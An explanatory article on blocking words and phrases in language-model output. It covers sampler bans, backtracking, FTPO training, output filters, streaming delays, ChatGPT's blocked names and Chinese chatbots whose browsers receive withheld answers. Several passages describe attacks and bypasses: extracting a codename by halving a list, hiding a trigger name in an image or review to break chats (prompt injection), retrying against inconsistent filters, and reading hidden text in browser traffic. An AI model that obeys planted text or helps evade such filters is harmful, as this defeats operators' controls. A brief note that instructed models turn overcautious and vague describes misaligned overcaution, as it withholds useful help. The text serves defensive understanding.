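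Blocking a secret requires a strength of 1, but other settings also matter. In the configuration file that Paech and colleagues published, an option that forces the sampler to find a replacement is off by default, so some patterns survive when the sampler finds no coherent alternative. According to the same file, the software ignores case but skips a match with a letter directly before or after it, so that a ban on "cat" does not affect "cation". By that rule, a ban on "Larkspur" would miss "Larkspurs", so the company would have to list the plural separately.

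If the operator streams answers, backtracking requires the server to delay the text, just as an output filter does. The delay is a token or two for a codename, but it can be longer for a pattern such as "It's not X, it's Y", which can run across two sentences.

ExLlama, a program for running open models, also lets users ban strings outright. Paech and colleagues describe a related method from Zhang and colleagues, who trained a model to produce a special reset marker when it detects that its own text is unsafe, and then retry the sentence. Unlike Antislop, which uses only a list, this method depends on the model's judgement.

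### Tests on thousands of patterns

Paech and colleagues built Antislop to remove "slop", words and phrases that models use far more often than people do. They compared 2,000 stories by Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, with human writing. The name "Elara" appeared about 85,000 times as often in the model's stories, and the phrase "heart hammered ribs", counted with minor words removed, appeared about 1,200 times as often. They turned such patterns into blocklists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 entries and had the model write 1,000 texts with each combination of method and blocklist. GPT-5 then scored the texts for grammar, coherence, repetition and overall quality. Without a blocklist, the average score was 67.8 out of 100.

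The sampler removed every listed pattern and slightly raised the score, but token bans with a bias of −100 made the writing much worse. With 8,000 patterns, the score fell to 28, and the text was repetitive, misspelt and often incoherent. Paech and colleagues consider token bans unusable even at 2,000 patterns.

The collapse comes from the "catatonic" problem repeated thousands of times. Each banned pattern removes its first token from the whole text, so thousands of patterns leave little ordinary vocabulary. Banning one codename would do much less damage, so the result applies more to long blocklists than to token bans in general. The tests also covered only creative writing, and a language model judged the output. Paech and colleagues call for human ratings and tests in other fields.

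Backtracking slows generation because the model has to replace the text that the sampler discards. With large blocklists, this can happen hundreds of times in one text. On a single Nvidia H100 AI chip, the amount of text generated per second fell by 69 percent with 1,000 patterns and by 96 percent with 8,000.

Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures. Their faster version generates text in chunks and searches only after each chunk, so it often discards more than the banned phrase. Most operators need far fewer than 1,000 patterns. If a blocklist contains only "Larkspur", backtracking happens only when the model writes that name. This should be rare in a support chat, so the average delay should be small.

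### Training the phrase out of the model

Each time the sampler backtracks, it records a token the model should not have chosen and several that would have fitted. Paech and colleagues train the model on these records so that it avoids the patterns without a sampler. They call the method Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO).

One training example contains a request for a story and the opening "Once upon a time, Princess". The rejected next token is "Elara", and the preferred ones are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". Training adjusts the model's scores to reduce a penalty, which for each preferred token is

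ln(1 + e^(m − Δ))

where Δ is the preferred token's score minus the score of "Elara", and *m* is the lead that the training aims for. The method averages the penalty over the preferred tokens. A token counts for less as its lead approaches *m*, and for nothing once it gets there. The default *m* is 2, which makes "Freya" about seven times as likely as "Elara".

Two further penalties limit how much the model changes. One keeps the scores of "Elara" and its replacements from moving far from their original values, but allows small changes without penalty. The other is stricter and discourages any change to the scores of the other tokens in the vocabulary.

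These restraints matter because the training works against the model's strongest tendencies. When Paech and colleagues effectively removed the limit on the lead, the model avoided 98 percent of the patterns, but its writing score fell to 19.6 and it began to repeat single words. Without the first of the two further penalties, the model avoided 95 percent and scored 39.7.

The table compares FTPO with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common way of training a model on pairs of better and worse answers. "Removed" is how much the number of banned patterns fell compared with the original model. The original model's writing score was 67.8.

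| Patterns on the list | FTPO: removed | FTPO: writing score | DPO: removed | DPO: writing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 82% | 63.0 |
| 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 81% | 58.2 |
| 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 81% | 54.6 |

FTPO also kept the variety of the model's vocabulary between 95 and 101 percent of its original level, while DPO reduced it to 74 percent with the longest list. FTPO worked less well on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, which tended to become repetitive when trained this way. When Paech and colleagues limited the training to that model's final layer, FTPO removed only 66 percent of the patterns on a list of 1,000.

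A model trained with FTPO runs at full speed, which makes the method attractive for correcting a style. It is too weak on its own to block the trademark or the secret, because removing 92 percent of occurrences still leaves about one in twelve. The operator also needs access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

### The Taboo experiment

*Don't Say It!* used the word-guessing game Taboo to compare an instruction, a token ban, backtracking and a change to the model's internal activity. In Taboo, a player describes a target word without using the five forbidden words on a card, and the others try to guess the target. The forbidden words are the obvious ones to use, so they are hard to avoid.

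The researchers copied 194 Italian cards from the board game and gave them to two open models, Google's Gemma-3-4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They ran GPT-OSS once with reasoning and once without. Each description could have up to 30 words. A description failed if it contained a forbidden word, a word with the same root, or the target word itself.

In the first condition, the models received no list of forbidden words. In the second, the prompt listed the words and told the models to avoid them and any other word with the same root. The token ban computed the roots in advance and set every matching token's probability to zero throughout the answer. The backtracking method let the model finish each word, then compared the word's root with the list. If they matched, it returned to the word's first token and blocked that token at that position.

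| Model | Method | Followed the rules | Used a forbidden word or root | Leaked the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | No rule | 34.0% | 64.4% | 1.5% |
| Gemma | Instruction | 91.2% | 7.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemma | Token ban | 98.5% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Gemma | Backtracking | 96.4% | 0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma | Feature steering | 55.7% | 43.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-OSS, no reasoning | No rule | 24.7% | 70.1% | 12.9% |
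| GPT-OSS, no reasoning | Instruction | 72.2% | 24.7% | 3.1% |
| GPT-OSS, no reasoning | Token ban | 82.5% | 0% | 17.5% |
| GPT-OSS, no reasoning | Backtracking | 82.0% | 0.5% | 17.5% |
| GPT-OSS, reasoning | No rule | 34.0% | 63.4% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS, reasoning | Instruction | 97.4% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS, reasoning | Token ban | 92.3% | 0% | 7.7% |
| GPT-OSS, reasoning | Backtracking | 87.1% | 1.5% | 12.4% |

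Some descriptions failed in more than one way, and a few reasoning runs used up their 2,048 tokens without producing an answer, so the rows do not always add up to 100 percent.

The token ban never let a forbidden word or root through, and backtracking let one through in at most 1.5 percent of descriptions. Nearly all the remaining failures were leaks of the target. GPT-OSS without reasoning leaked the target on 17.5 percent of cards (about 34 of 194) under either method.

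The prompt never told the models to avoid the target because the researchers wanted to see how often the models would use it on their own. An operator could prevent most of these leaks by adding the target to the blocklist. But the pattern is still a risk for anyone trying to keep a secret. If the engineer's article gives both the name "Larkspur" and an internal model number, blocking the name makes the model number more likely to appear in its place.

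Reasoning raised GPT-OSS's compliance with the instruction from 72.2 to 97.4 percent. With reasoning, the instruction alone did better than either block, mainly because the model leaked the target less often. The likely reason is that a model that has read the rule can plan a description that avoids the forbidden words, whereas a block takes effect only when the model is about to use one. Gemma, which did not reason, did better with the blocks. Its results with the token ban and with backtracking differed by only four cards, too few to rank the two methods.

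The token ban let no forbidden words through, but only because it banned far too many tokens. One card had the target "accipicchia", an exclamation of surprise, and its forbidden list included the phrase "per la miseria". The software treated "per" ("for") and "la" ("the") as forbidden roots and banned every token that shared a beginning with them, 2,171 in all. These included pieces of unrelated words such as "larghezza" ("width"). On average, the software banned 469 of the vocabulary's 262,145 tokens per card. Backtracking, by contrast, intervened only after the model had written a forbidden word.

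A description can follow every rule without being useful, so the researchers also asked people to guess the targets. People guessed correctly from 38 percent of the descriptions produced with the token ban and backtracking, and from 23 percent of those produced with the instruction. The researchers suggest that an instructed model becomes overcautious and vague, while a blocked one has to find a more precise paraphrase. The samples were small, so chance could explain much of the gap. All the models gave much worse clues than people, whose prepared written descriptions led to a correct guess 85 percent of the time.

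### Steering internal features

The last method in the experiment, feature steering, is meant to suppress the idea behind a word before the model chooses any token. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept.

For each forbidden word, the researchers gave Gemma the Italian for "The forbidden word is", followed by the word, and noted which feature responded most strongly. They averaged the directions of the features for all the forbidden words on a card. While Gemma wrote its description, they pushed its internal state away from that average at every step:

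h′ = h + α‖h‖d

Here *h* is the internal state at layer 29 of 34, ‖h‖ is its size, *d* is the average direction and α sets the strength and sign of the push. The prompt did not mention the forbidden words.

Steering raised compliance from 34.0 to 55.7 percent, compared with 91.2 percent for a plain instruction. Forbidden words still appeared verbatim in 31 percent of descriptions. A feature can respond reliably to a concept but have little influence on which word the model writes.

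Steering also had worse side effects. In the sample that people judged, 45 percent of the steered descriptions switched partly or wholly from Italian into another language, compared with 6 percent under the token ban and backtracking. For "semolino" (semolina), the steered model described a small, hard bump on the skin. People still guessed 31 percent of the steered descriptions correctly, more than under the instruction, but that is little help to an operator who needs to keep a particular string out of the text.

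## Searching the finished text and removing the phrase

An operator that rents a model from another company has little control over the generation loop, but it can still search the text before the customer receives it. An output filter converts the text to a standard form, looks for phrases on the blocklist, and acts on any match. It works even if the model strongly tends to use a blocked phrase, because it checks the text after the model has produced it. The harder parts are deciding which spellings count as a match and what to do with the rest of the answer.

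### Normalising the text

A computer compares characters by their numeric codes, and "L" and "l" have different codes. Normalisation removes such differences from both the text and the blocklist before the search. The simplest step is to convert everything to lower case. Accents are harder to handle because software can store "é" either as one character or as a plain "e" followed by an accent mark, and the two look identical on screen. Google lets customers ignore accents, so that "cafe" on the blocklist also matches "café".

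A filter can also drop punctuation and spaces. "LARK-SPUR" becomes "lark-spur" and then "larkspur", which matches the list. The customer should still receive the original text, so the filter searches a normalised copy and records each character's position in the original. It needs those positions to work out which nine characters to remove.

Every difference that normalisation removes can create a false positive. For example, "The lark spurned the crumbs" contains "larkspur" once the spaces are removed. A company worried only about accidental uses of a phrase needs to do little more than convert the text to lower case, since a model that reproduces a sentence from an engineer's article will probably keep the article's spelling. Deliberate respelling is a much larger problem.

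### Matching the phrases

The filter then needs a rule for what counts as a match. Google Cloud's *Configure the assistant* describes two options, using "Hello" as the banned phrase. A simple string match rejects both "Hello world" and "Helloworld". A word-boundary match rejects "Hello world" but accepts "Helloworld", because "Hello" is not a separate word there.

A simple string match suits "Larkspur", which rarely occurs inside another word, and it also catches "Larkspurs". If the codename were "Ark", the same rule would block "market" and "dark", so the company would need word boundaries. A word-boundary rule for "Larkspur" would miss "Larkspurs", as the Antislop Sampler's rule does. It would also miss a link to "larkspur_setup.pdf", because most regular-expression software treats an underscore as part of a word.

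Microsoft's *Quickstart*, a guide to its text-moderation service, gives `b[i1][a@][s\$]` as an example of a regular expression. Each pair of square brackets lists alternatives for one position, so the pattern covers eight spellings of "bias", including "b1as" and "bi@$". The router company could use `l[a@]rk[ -]?spurs?`, in which a question mark makes the item before it optional. It covers 12 spellings, with two choices for the "a", three for the gap (a space, a hyphen or nothing) and two for the ending.

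Searching for one phrase takes almost no time, but a list may have thousands. Checking an answer against 10,000 phrases one at a time would mean reading it 10,000 times. In 1975, Alfred Aho and Margaret Corasick published a faster algorithm that reads the text only once. It merges all the phrases into a tree in which phrases with the same beginning share a branch, then moves along the tree one character at a time. If the next character does not fit, the algorithm jumps to the longest ending of the text read so far that could begin a phrase on the list. With "larkspur" and "spurge" on the list, for example, it finds "larkspur" and continues from "spur" without going back. The search time depends mainly on the length of the text, not on the number of phrases.

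The large cloud companies offer simpler controls than this. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes a filter that finds only exact matches and limits custom phrases to three words. A company blocking a confidential five-word slogan would have to list part of it. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service accepts exact strings or regular expressions of up to 1,000 characters. A new term takes effect after about five minutes, which matters if the codename has just leaked.

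| Service | Matching | Size of the list | Action when an answer matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, Bedrock | Exact words and phrases | 10,000 items | Replace the answer with a set message, or only report the match |
| Microsoft, Azure OpenAI | Exact strings or regular expressions | 10,000 terms per list | Cut the answer off at the match |
| Google Cloud, Gemini Enterprise | Simple string or word boundary | Not stated | Reject the text |

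Microsoft keeps separate lists for prompts and answers. Another Google product applies one list to both. According to Google Cloud's *Agent settings*, generation fails if a banned phrase appears in either, and the list adds some delay to every call. If the check covers the whole prompt, the router company's own instruction "Never mention Larkspur" would make every answer fail.

### What the customer sees after a match

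Suppose the model answers a customer with "Yes, our new router, the Larkspur, ships in March." The filter finds the codename and can do any of the following.

| Action | What the customer reads |
|---|---|
| Delete the word | Yes, our new router, the , ships in March. |
| Mask the word | Yes, our new router, the ***, ships in March. |
| Substitute a phrase | Yes, our new router, the future model, ships in March. |
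| Stop at the match | Yes, our new router, the |
| Replace the answer | Sorry, I can't help with that. |
| Generate a new answer | I can't comment on future products, but I can compare our current routers. |

The first three actions remove the name but leave the release date. They suit the trademark case, where only the name is a problem and the rest of the answer helps the customer. They do little for secrecy, because the sentence still confirms that there is a new router and the gap shows where its name belongs. Cloudera's *Content filters in Guardrails* describes a mask of three asterisks, which at least hides the length of the word. TrueFoundry's *Word Filtering* gives "[FILTERED]" as the default replacement, which the operator can change. No single substitute will fit the grammar of every sentence in which the word might appear.

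Stopping at the match leaves a broken sentence and shows where the forbidden word would have been. Microsoft's service also labels the answer "content_filter" and returns the name of the list that matched. The service in the *Quickstart* returns the matched term itself. Software that passed these reports to the browser would show the customer the codename the filter had just removed. The operator's records also need protection, since AWS warns that blocked content appears as plain text in its logs if logging is switched on.

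Replacing the whole answer reveals less but discards everything useful in it. Google Cloud's *Generative fallback* describes a version in which the chatbot gives its standard reply instead. *Denied words*, a help page for a chatbot-building product, suggests running a passage scripted for the situation, which could offer to connect the customer with a person.

Even if the filter replaces blocked replies with a set message, a competitor can find the codename by asking the chatbot to repeat flower names. The competitor starts with a list of 1,000 names that includes the codename and asks for half of them. If the reply is blocked, the codename is in that half; otherwise, it is in the other half. Each question halves the list, so ten are enough (2¹⁰ = 1,024). If the filter instead cuts the reply off at the match, one question may be enough, because the reply will stop just before "larkspur".

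Generating a new answer is the least noticeable option, because the customer sees only a longer pause. It works well when the phrase is rare. If 5 percent of answers to a question contain "Larkspur" and the attempts are independent, three in a row will contain it about once in 8,000 times. In Rana's hardest group of prompts, where 44 percent of answers broke the ban, all three attempts would fail about 9 percent of the time, so the operator needs a set message for when every attempt fails. The operator also has to pay for text that nobody reads, since Microsoft charges for tokens generated before a filter takes effect.

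AWS also lets customers record matches without acting on them. The router company could do this for a week to see which answers the filter would block before turning on blocking.

### Holding back streamed text

Every action is easier if the filter waits for the complete answer. Bifrost, a gateway between applications and models, does this with streamed output when it uses AWS's filters, so the customer sees nothing until the model has finished.

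The filter can show text sooner by holding back only the last seven characters, as in this example, where the text arrives in three chunks.

| New chunk | The filter sends | The filter keeps |
|---|---|---|
| "Our next router is the " | "Our next router " | "is the " |
| "Lark" | "is t" | "he Lark" |
| "spur" | nothing yet | "he Larkspur" |

The kept text now contains the whole name, and none of the name has reached the customer. The filter can send "he " to finish the word "the", then mask the name or stop. If the third chunk had been "in", making the surname "Larkin", the filter would have sent "he" and continued.

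A better filter holds back only text that could be the start of a forbidden phrase. It sends the whole first chunk at once and holds back just "Lark" from the second. The current position in Aho and Corasick's tree shows how much of a phrase has matched, and therefore how many characters to hold back. Most text then passes without delay.

Looser matching requires a longer hold-back. A whole-word rule adds one character, because the filter needs the next character to distinguish "Larkspur" from "Larkspurs". If the filter also ignores hyphens and spaces, it must keep 14 characters to catch the 15-character "L-a-r-k-s-p-u-r". If each of the seven gaps between letters can contain up to *k* spaces or hyphens, the longest version has 8 + 7*k* characters and the filter must keep 7 + 7*k*, which is 28 when *k* is three. With no limit on *k*, no fixed number of characters is enough, and the filter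 has to count letters instead.

The table gives the delay for an assumed generation speed of 50 tokens a second and Anthropic's average of 3.5 characters per token.

| Text kept back | Delay |
|---|---|
| 7 characters | 0.04 seconds |
| 14 characters | 0.08 seconds |
| 50 characters | 0.3 seconds |
| 50 tokens | 1 second |
| A whole answer of 300 tokens | 6 seconds |

The delay does not grow over a long answer, because all the text arrives late by about the same amount. The time the check takes adds to this delay.

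Searching for a codename therefore takes few resources, but commercial filters often keep much more text than the search needs. AWS's filter for AI agents checks text every 50 characters by default. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, a guide to connecting the company's gateway to AWS's filters, uses an example of 50 tokens. A 300-token answer has about 1,050 characters, so checking it every 50 characters takes 21 calls to the filter. These services also run classifiers, which need longer passages to judge meaning.

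If a filter checked each 50-character chunk alone, a chunk boundary would split an eight-letter word 14 percent of the time (7 of 50 possible positions). An operator that relies on a provider's filter should place the codename at many points in a long answer and check that the filter always finds it.

Some developers find the delay annoying. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream* describes text that arrives slowly and in big chunks, and passes on users' fix of switching Azure to its asynchronous filter. In that mode, Microsoft guarantees a warning only within about 1,000 characters of the violation, so at the speed assumed above, the codename could be on the screen for almost six seconds before the warning arrives. Microsoft suggests that the application then remove the text. AWS does not support masking in its own asynchronous mode. Microsoft recommends the default, slower mode for customer-facing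 chatbots in regulated industries.

### How harmless answers get blocked

A filter that matches "Larkspur" without error can still be wrong about most of the answers it blocks. Suppose the support chatbot gives 50,000 answers a week, of which five leak the codename and 25 mention the city of Larkspur because a customer there has ordered a router. The filter blocks all 30, so five in six of its blocks are false positives. This share rises as leaks become rarer.

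The company could add an exception for "Larkspur, California". This would work in the trademark case, but a competitor looking for the secret could defeat it by asking the chatbot to write ", California" after every product name.

The best-known case of this problem involved people's names. In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not write "David Mayer". According to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024), the chatbot began to answer, then deleted the text on the screen and displayed "I'm unable to produce a response." 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that including the name anywhere in a message, even mid-conversation, had the same effect and ended the chat.

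404 Media also described a test in which a user asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. The error appeared again, probably because ChatGPT reversed the letters and a filter then found the name David Mayer in its answer. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica likewise attributed the errors to a hard-coded filter on the model's output. As Willison noted, OpenAI's programming interface was unaffected, so the block was in the ChatGPT apps and not in the model.

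Users soon found five more names: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who studies the internet and directs the Berkman Klein Center, compared the result to the Windows "blue screen of death" (Berkman Klein Center, 2024).

### What OpenAI confirmed

OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" the name David Mayer and confirmed that it had fixed the error. Mind Matters, quoting TechCrunch, reported that these were internal privacy tools. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found that the other names were still blocked after the fix. OpenAI did not answer Ars Technica's questions about those names.

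OpenAI confirmed that it had a tool for keeping names out of ChatGPT's answers and that the tool had blocked one name by mistake. Reporters had to infer why the other names were blocked.

The best evidence concerns Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT listed Hood among those found guilty in a bribery case involving Note Printing Australia, an entity of the country's central bank. Hood had worked there, but his lawyers said he was the one who reported the bribes and was never charged. Hood threatened to sue, and according to Ars Technica, OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements within the 28 days he had set. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* reports that a reader noticed ChatGPT failing on Hood's name about a month after the threat.

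| Name | What is on record | What reporters inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Threatened to sue over a false bribery claim in 2023 | OpenAI blocked the name because of his complaint |
| Jonathan Turley | Wrote in April 2023 that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment claim against him | OpenAI blocked the name because of his complaint |
| Guido Scorza | An Italian data protection expert who explained online how to have ChatGPT's data about him deleted | OpenAI blocked the name after a deletion request |
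| David Faber | No known complaint | Possibly a deletion request |
| Jonathan Zittrain | No known complaint or request for a block | No well-supported explanation |
| David Mayer | OpenAI said that a tool flagged the name by mistake | Possibly a deletion request by one of several people with the name |

Techdirt objected to Edwards's headline, which said "we know why", because his article offered much the same speculation as others had. Edwards replied in the comments that the filter began with Hood's settlement and that OpenAI, which read his articles, had never disputed this. His account of Hood is convincing, but OpenAI's silence is weak evidence about why the other names were blocked. Edwards's own tests also complicate his explanation. ChatGPT still produced the name of Mark Walters, a radio host who had sued OpenAI for defamation. Turley, whose name it blocked, said that he had not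 sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him.

At least one block lasted into April 2025, when MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, repeatedly asked ChatGPT "Who is Jonathan Turley?" and received the same error message. The group took this as censorship of a free speech advocate and noted that ChatGPT answered questions about one of his opponents, Nina Jankowicz. A leftover block from 2023 would explain the result just as well. Public evidence from 2026 about the names is lacking, so some of them may still be blocked.

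### People who share a name

A name filter cannot distinguish one David Mayer from another. Edwards estimated that hundreds or thousands of people have the name, and pointed out that a teacher with a student called David Mayer could not use ChatGPT to sort the class list. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* mentions a user who changed their name in ChatGPT to David Mayer and found that the chatbot would not acknowledge it.

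Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, told The Wall Street Journal that data protection needs a way to make shared names unique. A filter could block a name only when a second detail appears nearby, such as "mayor" or "bribery" near "Brian Hood". That would spare most people who share his name, but it would miss a false claim that used other words. After OpenAI removed the block on David Mayer, Entrepreneur found that ChatGPT called the name relatively common and asked which person the user meant.

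### Using the filter to disrupt a chat

If a chatbot ends every conversation that contains a certain phrase, anyone who can insert the phrase can end the conversation. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at the AI company Scale AI, demonstrated this by adding "David Mayer" in a pale, barely legible font to an image of a mathematical equation. When ChatGPT processed the image, the session stopped, and a user who had not noticed the name would not have known why. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text in material that the model will process.

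Edwards suggested that website owners could keep ChatGPT from processing their pages by adding a blocked name to the text. The article about the blocked names contained them, so ChatGPT might have been unable to read it.

The router company could face the same attack if its chatbot summarises customer reviews. A prankster who knows that "Larkspur" triggers the filter could put the word in a review, and any summary that repeated the word would fail. The attack becomes easier if the company also blocks the word in the input, because the model then does not have to repeat it.

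How much damage this does depends on how the company's filter responds. Masking would leave three asterisks in an otherwise useful summary, and generating a new answer might omit the word. Ending the chat, as ChatGPT did, lets the attacker do the most damage.

### Whether a block settles a complaint

Blocking Hood's name seems to have served its immediate purpose. Hood settled out of court, and ChatGPT could no longer repeat the bribery claim in a sentence that named him. Adding a filter is also much faster than retraining a model, which matters to a company facing a 28-day deadline. Techdirt concedes that such blocks may be the cheapest way to avoid legal threats, but says they are neither scalable nor sensible. It argues that responsibility should lie with users who publish a chatbot's claims without checking them.

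A name block is both too narrow and too broad as a remedy for a false statement. It leaves the model unchanged, and during the 2024 episode developers using OpenAI's programming interface could still get answers containing the names. ChatGPT could also make the same claim about "the mayor who used to work at Note Printing Australia", which identifies Hood without naming him. Celia Lam, a media scholar, similarly warned in The Wall Street Journal that AI tools can piece together scattered data about a person even after the name is gone.

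The block also removes true statements, so ChatGPT could not tell anyone that Hood had exposed the bribery. In 2023, Turley complained that ChatGPT had invented a scandal about him. In December 2024, according to MRC Free Speech America, he complained that it was censoring him. A filter that removed only false claims would resolve both complaints, but a list of phrases cannot do that because the model can word the same accusation differently each time.

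## Running the filter on the server or on the user's device

An output filter can run on the operator's server or in the software on the user's device. The code that searches the text can be identical, but only a filter on the server can keep a phrase from someone who wants to see it, because the operator has already disclosed any text that reaches the device, even if the screen doesn't show it.

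If a script in the router company's chat window replaces "Larkspur" with asterisks, a customer can still read the name in the browser's developer tools, which list everything the page receives. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the browser decrypts the text when it arrives. A customer who can program could also request answers directly from the server without loading the script. If the script removes the word a moment after it appears, even a screen recording will capture it.

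### The study of five Chinese chatbots

In work presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2026, Ablove and colleagues found this weakness in five Chinese chatbots: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao (from ByteDance), Kimi (from Moonshot AI) and Qwen (from Alibaba). They wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions with three experts on Chinese information controls, and put each one in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, for a total of 240 queries. Between 9 and 16 March 2025, they sent every query to each chatbot five times, for a total of 6,000 tests.

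A program opened a new chat for each query, typed the query one character at a time as a person would, and saved the answer that appeared on the page. The researchers controlled the browser, so they could also record and decrypt its traffic with the server. They compared the two records to find any text that the server had sent but the page had hidden.

The chatbots blocked queries at three stages:

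- **Input:** the server rejects the question before any search or answer begins.
- **Search:** the service starts to look for web pages, or has already found some, but stops before it sends any of the answer.
- **Output:** the server sends some or all of the answer, then the page removes it or cuts it short.

All five services blocked at the input and output stages. Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi also blocked at the search stage.

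| Service | Queries blocked at least once (of 240) | Share of its blocks that came at the output stage |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | 79% |
| Kimi | 117 | 53% |
| DeepSeek | 88 | 62% |
| Qwen | 62 | 26% |
| Doubao | 14 | 11% |

The totals count only blocks by software outside the model, so they don't rank the chatbots by overall censorship. A model that has learned to give the official line may never trigger a filter. When asked five times in Simplified Chinese why the foreign minister Qin Gang was dismissed, Qwen once described the change as a normal rotation of officials and four times mentioned reports of an extramarital affair.

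The filters also affected users outside China. When the researchers ran tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in February 2025, input blocking was just as consistent there.

### Answers that arrived and then disappeared

In one test, Qwen was asked "Who is the leader of China?" The server sent a complete answer naming Xi Jinping, but the page showed only a warning that the output might contain inappropriate content.

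Slides by Ablove and colleagues show a longer case. Asked about mass surveillance in China, Qwen first sent links to pages from Wikipedia, Human Rights Watch and *MIT Technology Review* to the browser. It then sent an answer in chunks of a few words, covering the monitoring of citizens and the detention of Muslims in Xinjiang. The text broke off mid-sentence while discussing CCTV cameras, and an error message followed. The page replaced the answer with a warning, but the browser had already received several paragraphs.

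Baidu-Chat revealed even more, because its server sent the whole answer and the page displayed only part of it. In an example about the Cultural Revolution, the page showed one 28-word sentence, while the traffic contained about 250 words. Sometimes the page showed only a word or two.

For DeepSeek and Qwen, the withdrawn answers were on average nearly as long as complete ones. Kimi usually stopped earlier. If Kimi blocked a query after searching, it sent none of the answer, but the browser had already received the search links, 27 per query on average. Some of the links that the chatbots returned led to sites such as Wikipedia and *The New York Times*, which are inaccessible in mainland China.

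The traffic also contained information about the filters. Baidu-Chat's messages included a field called "isSafe", and Doubao's had a numerical risk code that took one of four values whenever the service blocked something. Someone trying to get around a filter could use such labels to tell which attempts had come close.

Input blocks were very consistent. If DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao rejected a query at the input stage, it did so in all five runs. Output blocks were not. Of 349 queries that met an output block at least once, only 29 met one in all five runs. (The total exceeds 240 because several services blocked some of the same queries.)

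The question is the same in every run, but the model words its answer differently, and sometimes the new wording contains nothing the output filter blocks. The difference therefore does not mean that the output filters worked at random. DeepSeek blocked its answers to "Who is the leader of China?" in at least four of five runs in each language, because an answer almost has to contain Xi Jinping's name.

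A user can get past an inconsistent filter by asking repeatedly. If the filter blocks four out of five answers, three independent attempts have a 49 percent chance of producing at least one complete answer.

DeepSeek's filter blocked 73.5 percent of answers after a completed web search, compared with 11.7 percent when DeepSeek skipped the search. Search results may have brought sensitive details into the model's input, just as the engineer's article brings in "Larkspur". But DeepSeek may also have searched more often for the most sensitive questions, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

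These results describe the chatbots as they were in March 2025. Ablove and colleagues warn that the leaks may not last, since the companies update their services often.

### Why streaming leaks, and what waiting costs

To block a single codename, the server needs to hold back only a few characters, but a filter may need several sentences to detect a forbidden subject. If the server has already sent those sentences, it can only instruct the browser to remove them. Ablove and colleagues attribute the leaks partly to competition, since a chatbot that keeps its users waiting looks slow beside its rivals.

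Microsoft gives an example of the same problem in its asynchronous mode, which sends text before checking it. A user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the model begins to write them. When the filter detects protected text, it stops the answer and marks a passage of about 990 characters that it has already let through.

The delay can also have legal consequences. Microsoft promises to defend its customers against certain copyright claims, but warns that the promise may not cover text that the filter flags only after it has been sent.

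Alternatively, the server can hold the answer until the filter approves it. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output*, a guide to the company's filtering software, reports how long users waited for the first token in 20 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| With streaming | 0.55 seconds | 0.93 seconds |
| Without streaming | 3.68 seconds | 7.42 seconds |

Waiting for the complete answer therefore delayed the first visible text by about three seconds on average. The last word should arrive at about the same time, because the model needs just as long to write the answer either way. The delay affects users who would have started reading earlier.

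NVIDIA measured the faster figure with a setting called "stream_first", which sends each chunk before the filter checks it. This setting leaks in the same way as the Chinese chatbots, so the figure does not show how fast a secure filter can be. The chunks were also 200 tokens long. At 50 tokens a second, a filter that checked first would have to wait four seconds for each full chunk, so many short answers would arrive no sooner than without streaming. An operator that wants both security and speed needs much smaller chunks, which give the filter less context to judge.

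For the router company, a three-second delay is acceptable if it keeps a secret. A general-purpose chatbot would have that delay on every answer, though the great majority contain nothing forbidden.

### The duty to filter in China

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 prohibits content including incitement to subvert the state, separatism, material that harms the nation's image, obscenity, and false and harmful information. Article 9 makes the company that provides a chatbot responsible, as the content's producer, for what the chatbot generates.

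Article 14 requires a company that discovers illegal content to act promptly, for example by stopping generation, stopping transmission or removing the content. The company must also correct the problem, for example by training the model further, and report it to the authorities. Penalties range from warnings to suspension of the service and criminal prosecution.

Removing an answer halfway through fits Article 14 fairly well, since the company has stopped the transmission and removed the text. Article 9 is harder to satisfy, because the company has still produced the content and delivered it to a user's computer. The Measures do not address text that a browser receives but no longer displays.

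They also don't contain a list of forbidden words or require companies to keep one. A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is more specific. It took effect on 1 November 2025, after Ablove and colleagues had finished their tests. Under it, companies should use keywords, classifiers and other means to check what users type, and suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal content.

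An appendix recommends a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least once a week. The list should include at least 200 keywords for each of eight political and social risks, such as separatism and obscenity, and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. Those minimums add up to 2,500, so companies have to choose most of the keywords themselves.

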